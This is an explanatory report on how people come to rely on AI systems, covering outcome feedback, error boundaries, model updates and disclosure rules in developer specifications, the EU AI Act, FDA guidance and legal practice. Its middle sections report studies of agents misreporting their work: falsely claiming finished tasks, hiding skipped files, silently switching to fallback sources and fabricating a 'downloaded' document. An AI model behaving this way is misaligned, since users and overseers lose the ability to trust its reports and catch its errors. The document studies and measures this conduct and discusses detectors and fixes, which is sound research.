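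A real chatbot would have trouble doing any of this, because its users don't rate their trust after every answer and often never learn whether the answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier problems, and the best estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.51. A fixed threshold also doesn't depend on how accurate the system is. Trust of 9 out of 10 is excessive for a system that is right 64 per cent of the time, as one of theirs was, but it may be reasonable for one that is rarely wrong. Arguing against the more accurate system's answers could lead its users to return to their own worse ones.

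## Feedback after use: reports of actions and knowledge of results

An agent that books a flight or repairs a program does most of its work out of the user's sight. Afterwards it reports what it did, which helps the user decide whether to accept the work or check it first. At some point she may also learn whether the flight or the repair was any good. This outcome feedback usually arrives too late for that decision, but over many uses she can learn from it where the system tends to fail.

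### False reports of finished work

The best measurements of how accurately agents report their actions come from programming. Coding agents keep a record of every file they open and every command they run, so researchers can compare the record with the report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this for 435 reports that agents gave to developers working on public software projects. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 per cent), and three or more in 57.

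They also examined 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated its success, though it had often done real work too. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The true details make such reports convincing, since a developer who reads that 225 tests passed has little reason to check where the agent sent the files.

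After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6). These figures cover only the false claims that users noticed.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search a much larger sample of 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118, and in 22.6 per cent of them the agent had misreported its own work. Objections of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that involved misreporting rose. Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91 per cent of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back. Because the search relied on objections, these data also omit false reports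 that developers believed.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by setting the tasks themselves. They asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files, for example by checking a billing program for security faults, and to report what the review had covered. Each collection was small enough for every model to take in at once. A file counted as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the model. The researchers also planted faults in the files to see whether the agents would report them.

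| What happened | Runs (of 1,140) | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read something from every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 68 per cent of runs, and 80 per cent of their reports on those runs were misleading. Even if all 366 agents that read from every file had claimed a complete review, that claim would have been true in only 366 of 775 cases (47 per cent). The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most faults, but their users knew that the review had gaps.

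Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models from the same developer were no more open about the gaps. In a separate test, requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents increased the number of complete reviews, but most reports on the incomplete ones were still misleading. These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

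Developers look for the same fault and describe it in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false claims of completion in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on other agents' claims "without verifying them". In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviours found in the model's coding traffic. OpenAI had attributed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews in this test had misleading reports.

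How often agents falsely claim success also depends on the setting. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the actual state of the system they had worked on. In some simulated customer-service tasks, agents claimed success in 45 to 48 per cent of the cases they had failed. In telephone support, where the customer also operated part of the system, the figure was 3 per cent. This may be because a customer who can see that her phone still doesn't work will contradict a false claim before the conversation ends.

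### Silent fallbacks

An agent can also mislead by leaving out how it got its result. Suppose the tax chatbot cannot open this year's official table and uses last year's instead. Switching to a weaker source or method, called a fallback, can be sensible, and the answer may still be right. But if the chatbot doesn't mention the switch, the user will trust the figure as if it came from the current table.

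In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents running on 11 models with 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as asked. In one set, the user asked a question about an attached file, but the researchers had disabled every tool that could read it. An honest agent would have reported the problem or revealed that its answer came from elsewhere. The rate of doing neither ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2. In another set, the folder also held a readable file with a similar name. GLM-4.5 answered from that file without mentioning the switch 90 per cent of the time. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and saved it as though they had downloaded it.

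Agents are much more likely to admit a failure when their tools report one. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up facts such as a bank balance with a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value anyway without a warning, or refused for a made-up reason such as a company policy. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error message, but 45 per cent were when it reported success with the value blacked out. Across all eight types of failure, the rate was 14.1 per cent.

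The researchers then added one sentence to the model's instructions, requiring it to state, before answering, whether the lookup had succeeded or failed. The rate of dishonest answers fell to 0.9 per cent. Guo and colleagues had also tried changing the instructions, but with limited success. Sethi and colleagues argue that an instruction works if it names a state of failure that the model can report instead of answering. The two teams used different tasks and models, so their results do not establish whether this explains why one succeeded more than the other. Both parts of the experiment by Sethi and colleagues suggest an easy precaution, which is to have tools return an explicit error whenever they have nothing usable to return.

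### Action logs and checks against the real result

A log that software records automatically is better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own summary. It shows which files the agent opened and which commands failed. But a log can be long and technical, and users who rarely open the links under a chatbot's answer may not read logs either.

Yang and colleagues therefore propose that each important claim in a report should come with its evidence, the test conditions and whatever remains unchecked. For example, the agent could have reported that the plug-in started with a stand-in program and that nobody had yet tried it with the real one. In another case, an agent reported "All clean" after a code checker printed that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. If the report had included that line, a developer could have confirmed that the checker had run, but not that it had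 found no errors. The proposal applies the earlier lesson that explanations help when they make an answer quick to verify, but Yang and colleagues have not tested how it affects users' decisions.

Even an accurate log doesn't prove that the work achieved its purpose. The agent that uploaded its changes to the wrong place did upload them, so someone had to look at the intended destination to catch the mistake. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to book a flight can check the date on the airline's own confirmation.

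Software can do some of this checking, depending on what it examines. Advani asked language models to pick out false claims of success and found that they did little better than chance on one set of tasks and never exceeded an AUC of 0.65 on another. Surface signs such as a confident closing message influenced their answers. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the agent's records. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model caught only 60 per cent when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims in the report.

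A developer who counts only false statements may reward models for leaving out relevant information. In the file reviews studied by Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in 10 per cent of its incomplete reviews, by far the lowest rate of any model. But it did not mention the gap in another 66 per cent, so it would have misled users more often than Claude Opus 5, which made more false claims but had no such omissions. A useful test must therefore count relevant omissions as well as false statements.

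All these studies measured how accurate the reports were, but not how often users believe a false report, or whether a log or a detector would lead users to reject bad work without also rejecting good work.

### Learning where a system fails

Outcome feedback can help users work out a system's error boundary. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin advised whether each object was defective. Workers could accept its recommendation or press a button that supplied the right answer. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for pressing the button. Accepting therefore paid only when Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The researchers had generated the correct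 answers at random, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

Workers learned gradually, often one part of the pattern at a time. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. Workers earned more when a single rule described the errors, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules.

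It also mattered how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. Workers could still learn the boundary when Marvin was wrong about only 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule, as long as it was always right about the others. When it was also wrong about 15 per cent of the others, only about half the workers made the better choice, and they barely improved with practice. The payments may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's advice on the other objects now earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4 (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers lost little by pressing the button.

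The game was easier than real use because workers saw the result of each decision immediately and objects had only a few features. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers, to remove people who had not made an effort. The tax chatbot has the harder kind of boundary, because it gets some income tax questions wrong and some other questions right. Users of a general chatbot also do not know which of a question's many features matter.

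### Generalising from a few answers

Suppose a user asks the tax chatbot ten questions about income tax and later learns that all ten answers were right. This is a common experience, because a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right (0.95¹⁰). If she started with a uniform prior, meaning that she considered every level of accuracy equally likely, probability theory gives her estimate for the next answer:

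Expected accuracy = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2) = 11 / 12 ≈ 92 per cent

That is a good estimate if her next question is also about income tax. If it is about inheritance tax, which is outside the chatbot's scope, the chatbot will be right only 40 per cent of the time. She calculated correctly from her evidence but applied the result to a kind of question she had never tested.

More experience won't necessarily correct the mistake. If she keeps one running score for all her questions, it will settle near the chatbot's overall accuracy of 84 per cent. That is above the 70 per cent she would get alone, so she will keep following its advice on inheritance tax. She needs a separate score for questions outside income tax. If the chatbot gets two of the first five of these right, the same formula gives 3/7, or 43 per cent, which is low enough for her to stop following its advice on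 them. But only a fifth of her questions are outside income tax, so she will have to ask about 25 questions to get five of these, and she must first think of scoring them separately.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's performance on one question to predict its performance on another. They collected about 19,000 examples in which people saw what a model had got right or wrong and judged where else it would succeed, across 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks. People generalised in consistent ways that software could predict, but the models' successes often did not match people's expectations. In some cases, especially when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model did worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it.

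This can happen because success on hard questions raises people's expectations about other questions. A person who can solve a difficult equation can usually add up a bill, so trusting her with both is reasonable. If a language model solves the equation but makes mistakes with the bill, its success with the equation leads users to rely on the model where it is weak. Vafa and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4 generation, and newer models may fail in different places.

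A user who stops using a chatbot altogether after it fails on inheritance tax gets no more feedback on the outcomes of its advice, so she cannot find out whether she was wrong to stop using it for income tax too. The same happened to people who abandoned voice assistants after a few failures. Over-reliance is easier to correct in this respect, because a user who follows bad advice may experience the consequences.

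### Judging a system without knowing the outcome

People can adjust their reliance quickly when they are told the correct answers. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants matched their reliance to a language model's accuracy within a few interactions. They learned the correct answer to each question, which the researchers acknowledge may be rare in ordinary use. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear, and many historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a decisive answer.

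Without outcome feedback, users need some other standard. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited* (2021), Lu and Yin found that people in this position judge a model by whether it agrees with them. How well this works depends on how much they know. Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *u*, a chatbot does so with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

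Agreement = ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

A user who judges chatbots by how often they agree with her can underestimate the differences in their accuracy. If she answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and her errors are independent of the chatbot's, she will agree with a 95 per cent accurate chatbot on 68 per cent of questions and with a 60 per cent accurate one on 54 per cent. A 35-point difference in accuracy therefore appears as a 14-point difference in agreement. If she is guessing, she will agree with both half the time and learn nothing about their accuracy. If she and a chatbot share a misconception, perhaps because it learned from popular articles she has also read, they will agree on wrong answers.

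People can still spot large errors in advice by comparing it with their own judgment. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40 per cent too low, but participants were not told which.

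| Average per applicant | Accurate scores | Scores that were too low |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between participant's rating and score (0 to 100) | 14.7 | 26.9 |

Participants found the inaccurate scores more surprising, trusted the algorithm less after seeing them, and moved further from them in their own ratings. Statistically, surprise accounted for all of the effect of accuracy on trust but only part of its effect on the ratings. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the low scores also acted as anchors, pulling down the ratings of people who noticed that something was wrong. The evidence that surprise caused the loss of trust is weak, because the researchers chose surprise as the link between accuracy and trust after registering their plan, and participants rated surprise and trust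 at the same time.

Bar charts explaining each score did not help participants detect the errors. Those who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not. Participants also changed accurate scores by almost 15 points on average, which would make decisions worse if the algorithm were better than its users. A surprising score is a useful warning to someone who can judge a CV, but a novice may be surprised just because the advice is better than her own opinion.

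### Late, noisy and missing outcomes

In health, law and finance, the result of a decision may be a poor guide to the quality of the advice, even when the user learns the result. A patient whose cold clears up after she follows a chatbot's advice would probably have recovered anyway. A badly drafted contract clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a case in which lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have discovered this without waiting for the outcome, by looking up the cases before filing.

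Investment advice is harder to check, because whether it makes money depends partly on luck. Suppose a chatbot's tips beat the market 60 per cent of the time. After ten tips, a user could not reliably distinguish the chatbot from a coin toss, because ten tosses would come up heads at least six times about 38 per cent of the time. After 100 tips, the evidence would be stronger, because 100 tosses would come up heads at least 60 times only about 3 per cent of the time. But at one tip a month, the user would need more than eight years to receive 100 tips, and the model behind the chatbot would almost certainly have changed by then.

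Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice never finds out how staying would have turned out. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance is harder to detect in personal decisions like this but may matter more, because it can affect a person's well-being and sense of identity. The user can still examine the chatbot's reasons and check the facts behind them, such as how much notice her contract requires, but she should not treat a pleasant or unpleasant result as a test of the chatbot.

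### When an update changes the boundary

A user who has learned a system's error boundary may have to relearn it after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports experiments in which people made 150 decisions with a system's advice. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the system, which was right 80 per cent of the time, with one that was right 85 per cent of the time. People did better if the new version kept to the boundary they had learned, but if it made new kinds of errors, they did worse than if there had been no update.

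Two possible updates to the tax chatbot show how this happens. The user has learned to follow it on income tax questions and to answer the others herself. She gets 14 out of 20 of the others right.

| Version | Right on income tax (of 80) | Right on other taxes (of 20) | Chatbot's total | User's total if she keeps her habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 76 | 8 | 84 | 90 |
| Update without new errors on income tax | 76 | 14 | 90 | 90 |
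| Update with new errors on income tax | 72 | 18 | 90 | 86 |

Both updates raise the chatbot's accuracy from 84 to 90 per cent. But the second makes the chatbot wrong about four income-tax questions that it used to get right, and the user no longer checks its answers to those. The chatbot has become much better at other taxes, but this doesn't help her because she has stopped asking it about them. Her accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent, and she could not detect this from a higher benchmark score.

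Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers train new versions of a system to avoid errors on cases where users have learned to trust it. One measure is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If developers cannot avoid new errors, they could tell users which kinds of question the new version answers less reliably, since users' experience with the old version would no longer be an accurate guide to those questions.

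### Corrections that the system does not learn from

Users may also expect a system to improve when it has not changed. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, each with 180 people, on a program that sorted emails by whether they were about hockey or baseball. In the first experiment, the program got 5 of the 20 emails wrong. Some participants could correct its answers, some could suggest important words, and the rest could give no feedback. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the program would learn from it after the twentieth email, but they never applied the corrections during the experiment.

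Participants then predicted how the program would now classify an email it had got wrong earlier. Among those who had given feedback, 82 per cent expected it to be right this time, which was reasonable given what they had read. But so did 53 per cent of those who had given no feedback. Only 13 per cent of the no-feedback group explained that the program would not improve because it had received nothing to learn from. Others believed that such programs learn from their own mistakes, or get better simply by running. Many participants in the second experiment, which used a more accurate program, had the same misconceptions.

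This belief can turn a noticed error into later over-reliance. A user who corrects a chatbot's tax threshold may assume that the problem is fixed and stop checking thresholds. The correction usually affects the rest of that conversation, because it remains in the model's input, but it does not normally change the model. Some products save notes for later conversations, which makes it even harder for users to know what a correction has changed.

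Correcting a system can lower people's opinion of its current performance. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected a system thought it less accurate than people who did not, regardless of how its accuracy had actually changed. In the first experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues, people who suggested words also rated the program's accuracy lower than people who gave no feedback, but they expected it to improve more. Correcting errors may make people notice them more and also expect them to be fixed. The system could address that expectation with a short message after each correction, saying whether it will use the correction only in this conversation, save it for later ones, or send it to the developer with no immediate effect.

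## What developers' guidelines and the law require systems to disclose

AI companies publish specifications for how their models should behave, and laws and professional rules add further duties. Designers therefore cannot choose all of these signals freely. The table compares five sets of rules by the signals they cover.

| Rules | Who gets the information | Scope before use | Confidence in an answer | Inability to help | What the system did |
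|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Users | During the conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Users | During the conversation | Yes | Yes, though not always the reason | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Yes, with accuracy figures | Help with interpreting outputs | No | Automatic logs |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | Clinicians | Intended use and patients | Study results, missing data | No | Basis of the recommendation |
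| US law on deceptive claims | Consumers | Claims need evidence | No | No | No |

The first two are companies' instructions to their own models, so nobody outside the company can enforce them directly. Lawyers' duties are not in the table because they fall on the user, who must find out what the tool can do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version, which is organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A new section on human oversight also tells the model to make errors and risks visible, according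 to KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

In its guidelines, OpenAI (2025) told the model to say explicitly when it cannot carry out an instruction, and then to attempt the rest. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the guidelines in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

The first Model Spec, from 2024, put the case for expressing uncertainty as a ranking. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no numbers, but adding some shows what it implies. Suppose that the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2 points, and that an answer has probability *p* of being right:

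Confident answer: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

Hedged answer: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.5

The model should then decline to answer if *p* is below 38 per cent, hedge if it is between 38 and 88 per cent, and answer plainly above that. For a question about a drug dose, where a hedged wrong answer might lose 2 points and a confident one 10, the thresholds rise to 71 and 98 per cent. How much hedging the same ranking justifies therefore depends heavily on the stakes. Applying the ranking also requires a good estimate of *p*, and models' estimates are often too high.

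In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The constitution asks Claude to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make that clear instead of quietly delivering worse work. The constitution also asks Claude to follow the habits of a conscientious professional, which include being honest about what it did and didn't do and about any mistakes it made.

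Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and companies that build products on Claude cannot override this. But Claude does not have to say why it cannot help, so users may learn little from a refusal about what Claude can and cannot do.

OpenAI handles such conflicts with levels of authority. Nobody can override root-level rules, but users and developers can override user-level ones. Under a principle from September 2025, agents should disclose irreversible actions, such as deleting a file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level. He regretted the change, but reported an AI model's assessment that it would make no practical difference. It could matter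 when the developer and the user are different people. For example, a company that sells a booking agent might now be able to instruct it to omit side effects from its reports, though the Spec's general rules on honesty would still limit what the agent could claim.

Some limits come from the software around the model. OpenAI acknowledges that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops part of it, and the user may not know which parts the model still has access to. Requiring the model to be honest does little to help here unless the software shows the model or the user what is missing.

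### How well models comply

The Model Spec is a target for how models should behave, and OpenAI states in both the 2025 and 2026 versions that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec and noted what would count as compliance in each conversation. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded every response five times on a seven-point scale, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

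| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models did better than GPT-4o, including on honesty and transparency, though part of the gain may be because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The differences between the top models mean little, because a score of 87 per cent on 596 conversations has a margin of error of almost three points. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, and may have scored answers in its own style too highly.

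Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. There were also fewer than three conversations for each point in the Spec, so a system could score 87 per cent overall and still have a serious weakness in, say, admitting uncertainty. The test used simple text conversations, so it did not cover agents' reports of their work. It also predates the August and October 2026 versions of the Spec.

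A written commitment to honest reporting is weak evidence that a system will report honestly. In a test by Smyth and colleagues, most of Claude Opus 5's reports on incomplete file reviews were misleading, though a single demanding task isn't enough to estimate how often the model follows Anthropic's constitution overall.

Commercial pressure can also lead developers to include fewer caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI's note contains no figures on whether the update removed caveats mainly from right answers, which would help users, or from right and wrong answers alike.

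### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many systems for screening job applicants, assessing people's credit or marking exams, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to supply instructions that let a deployer interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must cover:

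- the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations
- its accuracy, including the measures used in testing, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people
- the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, for collecting and interpreting logs

The second item matters most for reliance. If the tax chatbot were a high-risk system, its provider could not report only that it was "right 84 per cent of the time" when it knew that accuracy fell to 40 per cent outside income tax. It would also have to disclose that drop, which would make the disclosure closer to a scope statement. However, Article 13 does not explicitly require providers to measure how well people do with the system's help, so a provider could report a high test score for a medical system whose users did no better than people with a search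 engine.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

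People need the power to override a system in order to rely on it appropriately, but neither that power nor awareness of automation bias ensures that they will. A recruiter who knows about the bias may still accept a bad ranking of candidates because she has nothing to compare it with. She may also overrule a good ranking to show that she is in charge.

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to tell companies that build on those models about the models' capabilities and limitations. From August 2026, providers must also make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This notice doesn't tell people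 what the system can and cannot do, and a similar banner had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues.

Even when Articles 13 and 14 apply, most chatbot users will not receive the required information, because it goes to deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. This includes a bank that scores loan applications, but not a customer asking a chatbot about her mortgage at home. Her chatbot is probably not a high-risk system either.

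### Clinical software and the right to check

In the United States, whether medical software needs regulation depends partly on whether users can check its advice. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. In outline, it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must support a professional's decisions, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

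The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains these conditions in guidance that it revised in January 2026. To meet the last one, it recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the data and logic behind the software, and the results of studies that tested it. It also recommends that the software point out relevant gaps in a patient's case, such as missing or unexpected data. These warnings apply to individual answers and could be useful, because a doctor who learns that a recommendation was made without a kidney test result knows to order the test.

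The guidance does not extend the exemption to software for urgent decisions, since a clinician may have no time to review the software's reasoning. Under the previous version, from 2022, software that offered one specific recommendation also generally fell outside the exemption, partly because clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer automatically. Under the more permissive 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A clinician who sees only one option then has to trust the developer's judgment that no other option was appropriate.

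This approach resembles Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. But the legal test concerns what a professional is able to review, and patients benefit only if she actually reviews it. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists model configurations from November 2026 that can search a medical index and return findings with citations, along with a notice that they do not replace professional judgment. A developer could use these citations to show clinicians the basis of a recommendation. But most participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ignored such links. Doctors might check them more often, but the law doesn't require developers to test whether they do.

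The exemption covers only software for professionals, so a program that gives the same recommendations to patients does not qualify. This makes sense if patients are less able to judge the reasons for a recommendation.

### Exaggerated claims: the DoNotPay case

General consumer law applies to products that these specialised rules do not cover. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against a company that makes deceptive claims about what its product does. In September 2024 it announced a case against DoNotPay, which sold a subscription service for legal problems and advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". The company had promised that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer and quickly produce valid legal documents.

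According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and did not employ lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. Under the settlement, which became final in February 2025, the company paid $193,000 and had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of those features. It may no longer claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

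This kind of rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which must test its product or stop making the claim. Customers do not have to read or understand anything, but in this case the correction reached some of them years after they had subscribed. The rule is also easiest to apply to explicit statements. A chatbot that answers every legal question fluently may give users much the same impression as the words "robot lawyer", but it is much harder to prove that a confident tone is a deceptive claim.

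### Lawyers' duties to understand and verify

Lawyers, by contrast, have a duty to know the limits of the tools they use. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules and guidance that apply in New York's courts. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an ethics opinion issued in 2024, advises lawyers to maintain a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

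In March 2026, New York's court system added a policy, effective 1 June, that permits the use of AI and offers a model rule that individual judges can adopt. If a judge adopts the rule, anyone who files a document must carefully review any AI-assisted text and make sure it contains no invented cases or statutes. Signing the document certifies that this review took place, and courts can impose sanctions if it did not. The rule also applies to people who represent themselves, many of whom have no help other than a chatbot.

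Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that these duties together amount to appropriate reliance, but that lawyers lack the evidence they need to practise it. They would have to know how often a particular tool fails at a particular task, how serious its failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies provide only some of this evidence. One found that general-purpose models answered 58 to 82 per cent of questions about case law incorrectly, and another found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Both studies tested particular products at one time, so a lawyer cannot learn from them how the current version of her own tool will handle a lease.

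A lawyer reviewing a draft can look up an invented case and find that it does not exist, but nothing in the draft shows that the tool left out a binding decision, so she has to do the research again to find the omission. Software helps only partly with errors in the citations that the draft does include. In a 2026 test that Williams cites, the citation checker that caught the most errors found 83 per cent of them, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Checkers reliably detected non-existent cases, but not real cases that a brief had misrepresented.

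Better evidence about where a tool makes mistakes could save its users time. Suppose a lawyer can write an internal memo in five hours. A tool drafts it in half an hour, with 30 citations that take eight minutes each to check, so checking them all takes four hours and she saves only 30 minutes. If the provider had shown that the tool almost never made mistakes with statutes but often did with cases, and only six of the citations were to cases, she could check just those six in 48 minutes and save about three hours and 40 minutes. In a court filing under the New York model rule, she would still have to check all 30, because the duty to exclude invented material has no exception for reliable tools.

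New York's court policy for judges and staff states clearly that general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal writing and research. It also requires them to use tools approved by the court system's technology division, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe. A clerk could easily take approval as a sign that the product does the task well.

### Do disclosure duties inform users or shift responsibility?

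Williams argues against these duties as they stand. When institutions cannot find evidence, they substitute procedures such as training courses, checklists, written policies and mandatory review. Guidance even tells legal aid organisations to track their own error rates, although they have little money or expertise to do so. If a filing contains an invented case, the person who signed it bears the consequences, while the provider may never have measured how often its tool invents cases.

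Procedures also do not guarantee a change in behaviour. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case from Mississippi, a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. The court ordered the lawyer to attend training. One case cannot show how often such policies fail. Nor can a public database that now lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident or how many errors the duty to check led lawyers to catch.

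However, lawyers have a duty to check authorities because they are trained and paid to do so and their clients cannot do it for them, not simply so that the provider can escape blame. A duty to disclose can also work without changing the habits of individual users. If Article 13 requires a provider to reveal that a hiring system performs badly for older applicants, an employer can decline to buy it, without relying on recruiters to notice the problem one candidate at a time. Regulators and courts can also hold a company to its published claims, as happened with DoNotPay.

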